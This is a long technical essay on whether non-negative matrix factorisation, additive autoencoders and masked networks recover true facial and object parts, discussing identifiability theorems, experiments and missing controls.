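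Sparse coefficients do not always have this effect. Hoyer also factorised small patches of natural scenes, after filtering them and separating bright contrast from dark. Plain NMF gave round blobs. Requiring a coefficient sparseness of 0.85 gave short edges and lines, which researchers consider better building blocks for such images. The right setting depends on the data and on what one hopes to find.

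### Non-negative autoencoders

An autoencoder with non-negative weights is the neural counterpart of NMF. Each hidden unit's decoder weights act as its basis image. The encoder computes the codes for a new image in one pass, whereas NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem to find them.

*Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* trains a network with a penalty of w² for each negative weight w and none for positive weights. Another penalty keeps most hidden units inactive on most images. The researchers trained the network on 300 of the ORL photographs, at half the original height and width, and compared it with NMF, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and an earlier non-negative autoencoder. They judged that their network's patterns showed parts of faces, while the other three methods produced whole faces. Increasing the penalty on negative weights made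 the parts smaller.

The new network also had the lowest reconstruction error on the 100 remaining photographs, at 5.5 compared with 7.6 for NMF, 8.6 for the sparse autoencoder and 15.7 for the earlier non-negative one. So in this test, its local patterns did not make its reconstructions less accurate than those of the other three methods.

The claim about parts is less secure. The researchers themselves say that most of the patterns contain several features together, such as an eye, a nose and a mouth. They measured sparseness with Hoyer's formula on handwritten digits but not on the faces. The pictures of face patterns show the encoder's weights, which determine what a hidden unit responds to. The component the unit adds to the image depends on the decoder's weights, which could cover a larger region.

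The network is not strictly additive either. It adds up the weighted patterns and a bias, then passes each pixel through a curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The bias can be negative, in which case it can cancel some of the brightness that the patterns add.

### When NMF recovers the true parts

These experiments don't settle whether NMF would find the true parts in a collection of images that was made of parts. Donoho and Stodden showed that it is not guaranteed to, even when the factorization fits the data perfectly and has no negative values.

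Suppose again that the true basis images are the left half (1,0) and the right half (0,1), and that the right half is always between half and twice as bright as the left. Then the basis images (2,1) and (1,2), which both cover the whole picture, fit every image equally well. The image (3,2) is 3 × (1,0) + 2 × (0,1), but it is also 4/3 × (2,1) + 1/3 × (1,2). In general, an image (l,r) needs (2l − r)/3 of the first and (2r − l)/3 of the second. Neither amount is negative, because neither half is ever more than twice as bright as the other. The data and the rules of NMF therefore give no reason to prefer the two halves.

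Donoho and Stodden describe the problem geometrically. Each image is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the non-negative combinations of a set of basis images fill a cone. NMF fits a cone that contains all the points and stays within the region where no pixel is negative. If every pixel of every image is brighter than some positive level, the points lie well inside that region and many cones fit around them. The factorisation can be unique if some images lie on the edges of the region. In the example, adding one image with a black right half and another with a black left half would leave the true halves as the only solution.

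This suggests another reason why the 1999 experiment may have worked. Preprocessing zeroed every pixel that was more than one standard deviation darker than the face's average. The images therefore contained many zeros, which put them on the edges of the permitted region.

Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF finds the true parts under three conditions. First, each image must be a non-negative sum of parts, each of which can take several positions. Second, every part in every position must include at least one pixel that no other part or position uses, a property called separability. Third, the collection must include all combinations of positions. For four limbs with four positions each, the collection has 4⁴ = 256 images, built from 16 basis images, one for each limb in each position.

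They built such a collection and named it Swimmer. Each picture shows a stick figure with four 6-pixel limbs and a 12-pixel torso. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso breaks the conditions because it is in every picture. Each picture shows exactly one left-arm position, for example, so we can include the torso in all four left-arm patterns instead of keeping it separate, and the patterns will fit the pictures equally well.

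The researchers knew the correct answer here, so their visual check was much stricter than looking for noses among patches. Photographs of faces fit the theorem's conditions less well. No picture in an ordinary set shows a mouth without eyes, and the shape of the head, like the torso, appears in every picture. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so NMF could still work on faces, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

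Limiting the size of the basis images can help with the ghosts. *Randomized block proximal method with locally Lipschitz continuous gradient* (2025) combines NMF with a strict cap on the number of non-zero pixels in each basis image, and reports that the basis images then identified every possible limb position in a collection of figures. A cap close to the size of a limb leaves little room for a torso, but choosing the cap requires knowing roughly how large the parts are.

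Separability also makes the factorisation easier to compute. If a pixel is lit only by the left arm in its raised position, its brightness in each image gives the amount of the basis image for that arm position, up to scale. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2011) uses this in an algorithm that finds a separable factorisation in a reasonable time and tolerates some noise. Without separability, the problem is NP-hard when the number of basis images can grow.

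### Recent results on uniqueness

Researchers have recently looked for weaker conditions that still lead to a single answer. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) calls separability relatively strong and relaxes it to sufficient scattering. Applied to the coefficients, this condition requires the basis images to be mixed in sufficiently varied proportions across the photographs. Among other things, each of K basis images must be absent from at least K − 1 photographs, which means at least 48 photographs when there are 49 basis images.

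Researchers usually combine this condition with a rule for choosing among exact factorisations, such as preferring the basis images that enclose the smallest volume. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) maximises the volume of the coefficients, which for an exact fit amounts to minimising the volume of the basis images. It states that the solution is unique, apart from order and scale, if the coefficients are sufficiently scattered and the data contain no noise.

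In *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, Qi, Chen and van der Heijden (2026) propose the opposite rule under almost the same name, which is to choose basis images that are as different from one another as possible. In the example of the two halves, if we scale each basis image so that its pixels add up to 1, the pair (2,1) and (1,2) forms a triangle with the origin of area 1/6, while the true halves form one of area 1/2. When the images reach both extremes of relative brightness, the minimum-volume rule picks the two mixtures and the maximum-volume rule picks the halves.

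But suppose the brightness came from two lamps, one lighting the left half twice as strongly as the right and the other doing the reverse. The true components would then be (2,1) and (1,2), but the maximum-volume rule would still return the halves. Either rule can give a unique answer, and whether that answer is correct depends on how the images were produced.

Qi and colleagues prove uniqueness for their rule when the basis images themselves are sufficiently scattered, which requires each to contain at least K − 1 zero pixels. In a test on artificial sediment mixtures with known ingredients, their method recovered the ingredients more accurately than the minimum-volume rule did. One ingredient that the minimum-volume rule recovered was about 92 per cent correct, with small amounts of two others mixed in.

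A factorisation can be unique even if some of its values are negative. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives the first necessary and sufficient condition for the uniqueness of semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative values in the patterns. The paper also covers a form of non-negative autoencoder that earlier work had analysed only for orthogonal patterns. Patterns that meet the condition would be the same in every successful run, but they could still cancel one another across the whole image.

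The evidence from real faces has changed less than the theory. Qi and colleagues applied their method to the same 2,429 photographs as the 1999 experiment, again with 49 basis images. The maximum-volume basis images were sparser than the minimum-volume ones, but there were no known true parts to compare them with, and the researchers judged by eye whether the images looked like parts of a face.

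## Why do unconstrained autoencoders spread an image over all their components?

Unconstrained autoencoders can draw anywhere in the image. When several of them add their outputs, the reconstruction error depends only on the total, not on how the image is divided among them. Joneidi's convolutional branches all kept traces of the whole face, which this error could not prevent.

### Moving brightness between components

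Take an exact decomposition into two components, x = x1 + x2, and let δ be any other image of the same size. Then

(x1 + δ) + (x2 − δ) = x.

Adding δ to one component and subtracting it from another leaves their sum unchanged, whether δ is a mouth, a faint copy of the face or random noise. For example, the strip (3,3,1,1) is the sum of a wall (3,3,0,0) and a door (0,0,1,1). Adding δ = (−1.5,−1.5,0.5,0.5) to the wall and subtracting it from the door turns both into half-strength copies of the whole strip, and the error stays at zero.

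With N components, N − 1 of them can be any images, because the last one can make up the difference between their sum and the photograph. For five components of 2,576 pixels each, that leaves 10,304 numbers free for every photograph.

So the error does not favour specialised components, but this alone does not explain why the components look like faces and not like noise. One reason is that the gradient of the squared error is the same for every component, −2(x − x̂), where x̂ is the sum of the components. Suppose that training could change every pixel of every component directly, and that all N components started at zero. Each step would add the same correction to each, and all of them would end as x/N, a faint copy of the whole face. Real branches start from different random weights, so their outputs differ, but the correction still points each of them towards the whole face.

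The all-but-one residual does not remove this tendency. Suppose two branches each return nine tenths of whatever they receive, as a slightly imperfect copying network would. In the first round, the first branch returns 0.9x and the second returns nine tenths of the remainder, 0.09x. In the second round, they return about 0.82x and 0.16x. After five rounds, the most that Joneidi suggests, the amounts are about 0.66x and 0.31x, and with further rounds both approach 0.47x. At every stage, each component is the complete face at some brightness. Joneidi also recommends mixing each new output with the old one to reduce "ping–pong" between branches, which suggests that brightness moved back and forth during training.

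A convolutional branch applies the same filters across the whole image, so one that reproduces the edges of a mouth will also tend to reproduce other edges. To draw only the mouth, it would have to detect where the mouth is and suppress everything else.

The exchange is limited because a branch can add δ to its output only if its code contains the information needed to draw δ. A code of two or three numbers cannot describe the entire face the way a long code can. Joneidi does not give the length of the codes in the convolutional branches.

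### Penalties on overlap and on codes

The overlap penalty of Joneidi squares the inner product of each pair of components (the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products). It is zero for orthogonal components, but these can each cover the whole image. To see how many such pairs there are, split x into x/2 + w and x/2 − w. Their inner product is

|x|²/4 − |w|²,

where |x|² is the sum of the squared pixel values. It is zero whenever w is half as long as x, whatever pattern w has. For the strip, |x|² is 20, so any w with |w|² = 5 will do. Choosing w = (0,0,1,2) gives the components (1.5,1.5,1.5,2.5) and (1.5,1.5,−0.5,−1.5). Both cover all four pixels, and both the error and the overlap penalty are zero.

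Banning negative values would rule out these pairs. Even then, two components could contain alternate pixels, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and each would show a coarse picture of the whole face. One component could also contain the entire face while the others stayed empty.

The network can also reduce the penalties just by rescaling its branch outputs and codes. The overlap penalty applies to the branch outputs before the weights σ multiply them, so halving two outputs and doubling their weights leaves the sum unchanged but reduces the penalty on that pair to a sixteenth. Shrinking the codes reduces the sparsity penalty, as it does in the linear network. If the encoder divides its code by ten and the first layer of the decoder multiplies its weights by ten, the component stays the same but the penalty falls to a tenth. Repeating this can make the penalty arbitrarily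 small without setting any number in the code to zero.

Joneidi warns about such "trivial rescalings" and suggests normalising the decoder's weights or fixing the length of each output. Fixing the output's length prevents rescaling from reducing the overlap penalty but not the sparsity penalty, since a decoder with large weights can still turn a tiny code into an output of the required length. The usual remedy for sparse codes is to fix the length of the decoder's patterns. *PhysSAE* (2026), which writes the internal activity of a physics network as a sparse sum of patterns, gives every pattern a length of one. The code then contains all the information about scale, so a larger number always means that more of the pattern is present.

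Closing this loophole makes the codes sparse but does not make the images local, because a single non-zero number can produce a whole face, as in vector quantisation.

### What unsupervised training cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the difficulty is not limited to these penalties. They consider images generated by a few hidden quantities, called factors or latent variables, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. In a disentangled code, changing one factor changes only one number.

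Their theorem assumes at least two statistically independent factors whose distribution has a density. Under these assumptions, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every new variable without changing the distribution.

For example, let s measure how much a person smiles and l how bright the light is, and suppose that both are independent and follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Define

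a = (s + l)/√2 and b = (s − l)/√2.

The variables a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives them can compute smile s and light l and produce the same faces, so both descriptions give exactly the same collection of images. Someone who has only the images therefore cannot tell which pair contains the real factors, and a code that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other.

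Non-Gaussian factors remove this ambiguity in linear independent component analysis, but not here, because a nonlinear decoder allows nonlinear mixing. One can convert two factors to Gaussian variables, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to the original distributions. The theorem does not cover dependent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them.

They also trained more than 12,000 networks to see how methods performed in practice. All were variational autoencoders, in which the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution. They compared six methods, each at six penalty strengths, on seven sets of images with known factors, and trained each combination from 50 random starts. Most methods add a penalty that encourages the numbers in the code to be independent.

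The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random start. In many cases, the random start led a run with a poor penalty strength to score higher than a run with a good one.

Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels for the factors were also unreliable guides to which runs had succeeded. A further test used labels to choose the method and penalty strength, then compared the result with a randomly chosen network. With the same images and score but a new random start, the chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different set of images, and to 54.9 per cent when the score changed as well.

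The theorem does not rule out success when the decoder has a restricted form and the images have that form too. Locatello and colleagues make this point, and also suggest using weak labels, video, or interaction with the scene. In the example, the decoder has to combine a and b before it can draw a smile. A decoder that can only add a picture drawn from a to a picture drawn from b may be unable to do this.

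### When a sum of decoders recovers the factors

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, found conditions under which that restriction is enough. They divide the latent variables z into blocks z_1 to z_N and call a decoder additive if

f(z) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + ... + f_N(z_N).

In a picture of two balls, for example, z_1 could hold the horizontal and vertical positions of one ball and z_2 those of the other. This is the same arrangement of parallel branches, but the theorem also requires the real images to have this form. The conditions are as follows.

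- The images are x = f(z) with no noise, for an additive f that gives different images for different factors. Both f and its inverse have continuous second derivatives.
- The factors vary continuously. A distribution with a density satisfies this, while a factor that can only be on or off does not.
- The learned decoder is equally smooth and one-to-one, and has the same number and sizes of blocks as f. The encoder is continuous.
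- The decoder f is sufficiently nonlinear, in a sense explained below.
- The reconstruction error over the training distribution is exactly zero.

These conditions guarantee that, near any image, each learned block corresponds to exactly one true block. The pairing could still differ between distant regions of the data, but two more conditions make it the same everywhere. First, any combination of factors in the training distribution must be reachable from any other by a continuous path that stays within the distribution. Second, each block's decoder must be one-to-one by itself. The factors do not have to be independent.

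The numbers learned for one ball determine its position and contain nothing about the other ball. Recovery within a block is still incomplete, because those numbers might mix the ball's horizontal and vertical positions or stretch them unevenly.

Nonlinearity matters because a linear decoder allows factors to mix freely. If a pixel has the value z1 + z2, then substituting z1 = u + v and z2 = u − v gives 2u, which is still additive in u and v. Suppose instead that the pixel is p·z1² + q·z2². The same substitution gives

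(p + q)u² + (p + q)v² + 2(p − q)uv.

The last term depends on u and v together, so an additive decoder cannot produce it unless p = q. Each pixel has its own p and q, and the mixture would have to make the term vanish at every pixel.

The formal condition rules out such coincidences. It concerns the first derivatives of each block's decoder with respect to each of its variables, and the second derivatives with respect to each pair of variables in the block, including a variable paired with itself. Each derivative is an image, and all these images together must be linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero unless every weight is zero. Two balls with two coordinates each give four first derivatives and six second derivatives, or ten images in total. A moving ball provides plenty of nonlinearity, because a pixel in its path goes from dark to bright and back to dark, while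 a lamp that only brightens a fixed pattern provides none.

The theorem also limits what the components can exchange. If δ varied with the position of the second ball, the first branch would need that position to draw it, but its code describes only the first ball. The branches can therefore exchange only an image that is the same for every photograph. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that each learned component equals a true component plus such a constant image, and that the constant images add up to zero. So even perfect recovery allows marks in the components that cancel in the sum, and such marks appeared in their printed examples.

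### The experiments with two balls

To test the theory, the researchers trained additive and ordinary decoders on 64 by 64 colour images of two balls, using ten random starts for each type of decoder. They scored how well each learned block predicted its true counterpart, with a maximum score of 100.

| Images | Decoder | Reconstruction error | Match with true factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls move vertically | Ordinary | 0.06 | 70.6 |
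| Balls move vertically | Additive | 0.06 | 91.5 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions unrelated | Ordinary | 0.02 | 53.9 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions unrelated | Additive | 0.03 | 92.2 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions related | Ordinary | 0.02 | 78.1 |
| Balls move in both directions, positions related | Additive | 0.01 | 99.9 |

Both kinds of decoder reconstructed the images about equally well, so the error alone would not show which one had separated the balls. The additive decoder separated them much better, but it did poorly from a few random starts on the vertical images and from a couple on the images with unrelated positions. In the worst of these runs, the network drew only one of the two balls, so it had not met the condition of zero error.

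The researchers also broke the condition about continuous paths by removing all images in which the second ball was at a middle height, which left two separate groups. The average match fell to 69.5, but this exaggerates how badly the separation failed. In the run with the median score, each learned number still corresponded to one ball, and the score was low because one number did not rise steadily with the height of its ball.

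### Unseen combinations and hidden objects

The training images of balls moving vertically never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder could still draw such images because it had learned to draw each ball at every height, and adding two correct components gives a correct image even if the combination is new. On these unseen combinations, its error was 0.11 and its match with the true factors was 89.5, compared with 0.18 and 73.7 for the ordinary decoder.

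Lachapelle and colleagues prove that this holds in general under their conditions, but a new combination may not make sense. For example, two solid balls cannot occupy the same place, although each can be there separately.

Additive decoders cannot represent occlusion, where one object hides part of another. If the second ball moves in front of the first, some of the first ball's pixels disappear although its position has not changed. The first ball's decoder depends only on that position, so it still draws the hidden pixels. The second ball's decoder could cancel them with negative values only if it also received the first ball's position. Images with occlusion were therefore left out of the experiments in which the balls moved in both directions.

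Networks with learned masks can handle occlusion because each object's mask depends on the other objects. This dependence also means the networks are not additive in the sense of the theorem. Lachapelle and colleagues regard their analysis as a simplified model of such networks that only partly explains why they work.

An earlier theorem by Brady and colleagues (2023) requires that, for any given image, each pixel respond to small changes in only one block. This is stricter than additivity, at least among decoders with continuous second derivatives. An even haze over a wall would violate it, since every wall pixel depends on both the wall and the haze, but an additive decoder can represent the haze. But the earlier theorem needs only continuous first derivatives. It also assumes that the factors can take every combination of values, which additive decoders do not need.

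### Which conditions do faces break?

Photographs of centred faces, such as those Joneidi used, violate several of these conditions. Most seriously, a face is not a sum of independently controlled parts. When the head turns, the eyes, nose and mouth all move, so the pixels of an eye depend on the head's direction as well as on whether the eye is open. In the theorem, each factor belongs to only one block, so a block for the eyes and another for the mouth cannot both contain the head's direction. Putting everything into one block would satisfy the condition, but the theorem would then not guarantee any separation into parts.

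Lighting causes a similar problem, because it multiplies the brightness of the skin instead of adding to it. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results still hold if the image is a known invertible function of a sum, so taking the logarithm of the image could turn this product into a sum. Logarithms would not help with shadows that change shape as the head turns, or with glasses that hide part of the eyes.

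The data also have gaps. For example, no continuous path of photographs leads from a person with glasses to the same person without them. The theorem also concerns a complete distribution of images, while 400 photographs are a small sample, which a network can reproduce closely without finding rules that hold for other faces.

Even the alignment of the faces may make the theorem's guarantee harder to achieve in practice. If an eye stays in the same place and mostly becomes lighter or darker, the image changes almost linearly. The theorem requires only that the relevant derivatives be independent, however weakly, but an imperfectly trained network may not be able to use weak nonlinearity. Alignment may therefore help non-negative factorisation find facial parts while making it harder for additive decoders to separate factors.

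The theorem also requires the network's codes to have the right length, but nobody knows how many factors these photographs have or how to divide them into five blocks. If the codes are too long, the branches can again exchange images that vary from one photograph to the next. The theorem already allows any continuous encoder, so the all-but-one residual does not make up for any of the missing conditions. The linear branches fail simply because they have no nonlinearity.

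The failure on faces is therefore consistent with the theorem. If all the conditions held, the network would recover groups of factors that contribute separately to the image, but a group need not be confined to one region. An additive decoder could recover haze or a change in background light just as well as a ball.

### Unmasked models that found factors

Some networks have found recognisable factors without masks. *Disentangled latent representations of images with atomic autoencoders* (Newson, 2023) describes an autoencoder that writes an image as a sum of simple parts, each decoded from its own short block of the latent code. It learned disentangled codes for images made of simple curves and for images of blurred spikes. These parts are individual shapes with known positions, and the images come much closer than faces to meeting the conditions for additive decoders.

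*Unsupervised Learning of Compositional Energy Concepts* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2021) works with real faces, but adds energy functions instead of images. An energy function takes an image and a short code and returns a number, which is low if the image shows what the code describes. The paper's network, COMET, turns a photograph into several codes, then starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to lower the total energy. COMET is trained to reconstruct the original photograph this way.

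Adding energy functions is different from adding component images. Consider a single pixel x with the energies (x − 2)² and (x − 3)². Separately, they are lowest at x = 2 and x = 3. Their sum is lowest at x = 2.5, whereas adding the two pixel values would give 5. The components can therefore affect one another, which a plain sum of images does not allow.

On CelebA-HQ, a set of aligned celebrity portraits, the researchers labelled four components as hair colour, background lighting, facial expression and skin colour. They based these labels on pictures of the pixels to which each energy function was sensitive. They also put a component from one face into another, and the corresponding property appeared to change. This test is better evidence than the pictures alone because it shows what changing the component does, but only the researchers judged the results.

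Su, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Image Decomposition with Diffusion Models*, replaced the energy functions with diffusion models, networks that generate an image by removing noise step by step. For each code z_k, the network predicts part of the noise ε in a noisy image x_t, where t is the amount of noise. Training minimises

|ε − Σ_k ε_θ(x_t, t, z_k)|².

The predictions add up at each step, but each one also depends on the current image, which all the components have already influenced, so the finished image is not a simple sum either. The researchers had the network predict the clean image instead of the noise because this gave better reconstructions. They described the components for portraits as facial features, hair colour, skin tone and hair shape.

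The exchange argument applies to these predictions too, since adding something to one and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) expresses the same objective with an average instead of a sum, so K identical predictions of the complete noise would be a perfect solution. Su and colleagues use short codes to discourage this, and acknowledge that if the codes are too long, each component may capture the original image. They also found duplicate components when they asked for too many.

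The experiments on code length used rendered scenes with known lighting and camera positions. The mutual information gap measures how much more the most informative number in the code reveals about a factor, such as lighting, than the second most informative number does. The mean correlation measures how closely the numbers follow the factors. Higher is better for both, and each figure is an average over three runs.

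| Model | Code length | Mutual information gap | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 64 | 19.6 | 76.6 |
| Diffusion | 32 | 11.7 | 57.7 |
| Diffusion | 64 | 26.5 | 80.4 |
| Diffusion | 128 | 13.0 | 80.3 |

With 64 numbers, the diffusion model beat COMET on both scores. Going from 64 to 128 halved the information gap score but barely changed the correlation score, so whether a longer code does harm depends on the score used. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) warns that disentanglement scores do not always agree. Finding the best length required the true factors, which are not available for ordinary photographs.

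None of the face components was a separate eye or mouth. Hair has its own region, but the other components were either properties that affect large areas, such as skin tone and lighting, or changes to several features at once, such as expression. A component can therefore show traces of a whole face and still be readable. Joneidi's convolutional components might also have included lighting or expression, and edited faces could have revealed this.

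Both methods could find regions in scenes with several separate objects. Su and colleagues report that their method almost always separated the objects in simple rendered scenes, but they could not easily score this without masks. Du and colleagues made approximate masks from the pixels that each energy function was sensitive to, and compared them with the true outlines using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Their model scored 0.41 with long codes and no information about pixel positions. Shorter codes raised the score to 0.64, and adding position information raised it to 0.89.

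With the original settings, the same method had divided such scenes into objects, floor and lighting, so whether the components were regions or global properties depended on choices the researchers made before training. Du and colleagues obtained both at once by withholding position information from one of five components. That component captured the lighting and the other four captured objects, but the separation was incomplete, and one recombined scene had the wrong lighting in the centre.

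## What does a fixed spatial mask add?

Joneidi's second network produced whole faces, while his third produced local pieces. The only change he describes between them is a fixed mask in front of each branch. How much the third network had to learn depends on where the masks act, how wide they are and how well the faces line up.

### When the masks determine everything

Suppose that each mask multiplies what a branch draws, that its weights are all 0 or 1, and that every pixel belongs to exactly one mask. If the components add up exactly to the image x, each branch has to supply every pixel in its own region, because no other branch can draw there. The component of branch i is therefore

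x_i = m_i ⊙ x,

where m_i is its mask and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This is a crop of the photograph, and a pair of scissors would give the same result as a network. Branches can no longer exchange brightness, since no pixel belongs to two of them.

With fixed masks, the decomposition is identifiable, but it depends on the masks and not on the collection of images. On the strip (3,3,1,1), masks with the cut in the wrong place give zero error, and so do masks that separate the wall from the door.

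When codes are short, the position of the masks affects the reconstruction error. If each branch can only scale one pattern, masks that follow the real boundary fit both the strip (3,3,1,1) and the dimmer strip (2,2,1,1) exactly, while masks that cut elsewhere leave some error. This favours regions whose pixels brighten and dim together, which could be a mouth but also an evenly lit cheek.

### The size of Joneidi's masks

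Joneidi placed the centres of his masks at random. Each mask was a Gaussian whose half-height contour, the line where the weight has dropped to 0.5, enclosed about half of the image. At a distance d from the centre, the weight is

m(d) = exp(−d²/2s²),

where s is the standard deviation.

At the reduced size of 56 by 46 pixels, half of the image is 1,288 pixels. A circle with this area has a radius of about 20 pixels, and the weight falls to 0.5 at that distance if s is about 17. Because the circle is 40 pixels across, it fits inside the image only if its centre is in a central rectangle of about 5.5 by 15.5 pixels, which is 3 per cent of the image. For any other centre, the Gaussian has to be wider for the 0.5 contour to enclose half of the image. If the mask is centred on a corner, the contour needs a radius of 40 pixels.

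Such a window cannot isolate a mouth. In a face that fills the frame, the mouth might be 16 pixels wide and 6 high, about a thirteenth of the area inside the contour, with the eyes 18 pixels above it. A mask centred on the mouth would give the eyes a weight of 0.58 and the nose, halfway between them, 0.87. To reduce the weight at the eyes to 0.05, s would have to be about 7 pixels, and the contour would enclose 9 per cent of the image instead of half.

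The masks also overlap heavily. Two circles that both fit inside the image share about four fifths of their area on average, and at least half even when they are as far apart as possible. Wherever the masks fall, an average pair shares at least 40 per cent of its area. This is because the pictures show five components and the average pixel lies inside two and a half contours, so the overlap is smallest when half of the pixels lie inside two contours and half inside three.

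These numbers make the labels "eyes" and "mouth" harder to explain by the masks alone. A mask would be enough to produce a softly lit half of a face with a mouth near the middle, but training must have narrowed a component that contained a mouth and little else. A printed picture with one bright area could show either kind of component.

### A mask on the input does not confine the output

Joneidi's masks multiply the residual r_i that a branch receives, so the component is

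x̂_i = D_i(E_i(m_i ⊙ r_i)),

where E_i is the encoder and D_i the decoder. The decoder can still draw anywhere, provided that the code contains enough information.

A small part of a face reveals a lot about the rest. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) uses this to train a network, which has to infer a completely hidden facial region from the visible ones. A grin, for example, tends to go with curved eyes. The researchers treated both eyes as one region because otherwise the network could simply restore a hidden left eye from the right one. A branch that receives only one eye could likewise draw the other.

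A Gaussian also never reaches zero, so the mask dims distant pixels without hiding them. Suppose the mask on the strip is (1,1,0.5,0.5). The branch receives (3,3,0.5,0.5), and an encoder that doubles its weights on the right recovers the original values. In general, a linear encoder can cancel the mask by dividing its weight on each pixel by the mask's weight there, so a linear branch can learn the same whole-face patterns with or without such a mask. In practice, training may not find these encoder weights, since they would need to be 15 times as large for pixels 40 pixels from the centre.

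This would be harder for convolutional branches, because they apply the same filters everywhere and cannot easily amplify one corner more than another. If each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels, the output will be faint where the input is faint. This is probably why Joneidi's components looked local. The locality would then come from both the mask and the convolutions, and a decoder that builds the whole image from one short code might lose it. Multiplying the output by the mask as well would remove the doubt about location, but we still wouldn't know whether the pieces are parts.

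### The missing controls

A crop with no learning at all is the cheapest control. Dividing each mask by the sum of all five gives weights that add up to one at every pixel, so the components

x_i = (m_i / Σ_j m_j) ⊙ x

add up exactly to the photograph. Each one is a faded crop. If people can name these crops as easily as Joneidi's components, his network has not made the pieces any more readable. Pieces that were smaller than the crops, or that ended at the edge of the lips, would be evidence of learning.

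Joneidi added masks only to the convolutional branches, so it is also unclear whether the nonlinear network matters. One could test this by applying PCA to the photographs under each mask. If the resulting components looked as much like eyes and mouths as the network's do, a much simpler method would be enough.

Moving the masks would show how much the labels depend on lucky placement. The centres were already random, so this only requires drawing new ones many times and counting how often a component is named after a facial part. With short codes, one could also compare the reconstruction error of masks centred on the eyes and mouth with that of equally large masks elsewhere, as on the strip.

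A related test moves the faces while keeping the trained network and masks fixed. If the photographs shift down by ten pixels and the "eyes" component now shows eyebrows and forehead, the component was showing whatever appeared at a fixed location. If it still shows the eyes in their new position, the branch has learned something about eyes. Retraining on shifted or rotated faces would then show whether the branch can learn this without alignment. The first test would be too easy to pass with wide masks, because a feature that moves ten pixels from the centre of a Gaussian with s = 17 still has a weight of 0.84. With s = 7, the weight falls to about 0.36. Mask width is therefore a trade-off, since a narrow mask isolates a feature but loses it when the face moves.

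Repeated runs should keep the masks and change only the random start. Sharing masks makes some agreement between runs inevitable, so the faded crops again provide the baseline. The choice of score also matters. In *Latent space projections and atlases*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2025) warn that two brain maps can have a correlation of around 0.5 even if they overlap little, because neighbouring points have similar values. They recommend adding a measure of spatial overlap and checking against independent references instead of trusting visual plausibility. Neighbouring points in photographs also have similar values, so the warning applies to them too.

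### Separate eigenspaces for eyes, noses and mouths

Applying PCA to windows on the face is an old idea. In *View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces for Face Recognition*, Pentland, Moghaddam and Starner (1994) computed separate principal components for the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth, and called them eigeneyes, eigennoses and eigenmouths. They chose these features themselves and cut out examples from photographs of 128 people.

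The windows moved from one photograph to the next, however. For each new photograph, a detector tried every position and chose the one where the feature's principal components left the smallest error. It could find 94 per cent of left eyes with a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent. Across 7,562 photographs, the eye positions it chose were tightly clustered because the photographers had aligned the eyes when taking the pictures. Nose and mouth positions varied more because heads differ in shape. Aligning faces by their eyes therefore does not fully align their mouths, so a fixed mask for the mouth would have to be wider than one for an eye.

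Pentland and colleagues tested recognition on 45 people, using a neutral photograph of each to identify a smiling one. They left out the mouth, which a smile changes most. Local windows on the eyes and nose identified 95 per cent of the people, the same as whole-face eigenfaces. Combining the two methods identified 98 per cent, or about one more person. In three further examples (a beard, a painted face and a hand near the face), the local windows identified the right person when eigenfaces did not.

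People had supplied the parts, so none of this was discovery. The windows also didn't solve the problem of reading the components. We know that an eigeneye concerns an eye, but it is still a principal component, with positive and negative values across the whole window, and may be no easier to name than an eigenface.

People still define facial parts this way. *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses separate boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and measures how much hiding each one reduces a face's similarity to the original identity. Hiding the eyes reduced similarity the most and hiding the mouth the least.

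### Compact regions without fixed positions

A method can also require components to be compact and leave their positions open. Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2010), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, did this with a penalty on groups of pixels. For a pattern v, the basic form of the penalty is

Ω(v) = Σ_G |v_G|,

where v_G contains only the pixels in group G, and |v_G| is the square root of the sum of their squares. Each group is everything on one side of a straight line across the image. A group adds nothing to the penalty if all its pixels are zero, so the penalty encourages the pattern to empty whole sides of the image. The pixels that remain form a rectangle, or a polygon with up to eight sides if the lines can also be diagonal.

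On a strip of four pixels, the groups are the first one, two or three pixels from either end. The compact pattern (1,1,0,0) has a penalty of 1 + √2 + √2 from the left and 0 + 0 + 1 from the right, or about 4.8 in total. The scattered pattern (1,0,0,1) has a penalty of 6. Hoyer's sparseness formula gives both patterns the same score, as does any measure that ignores position.

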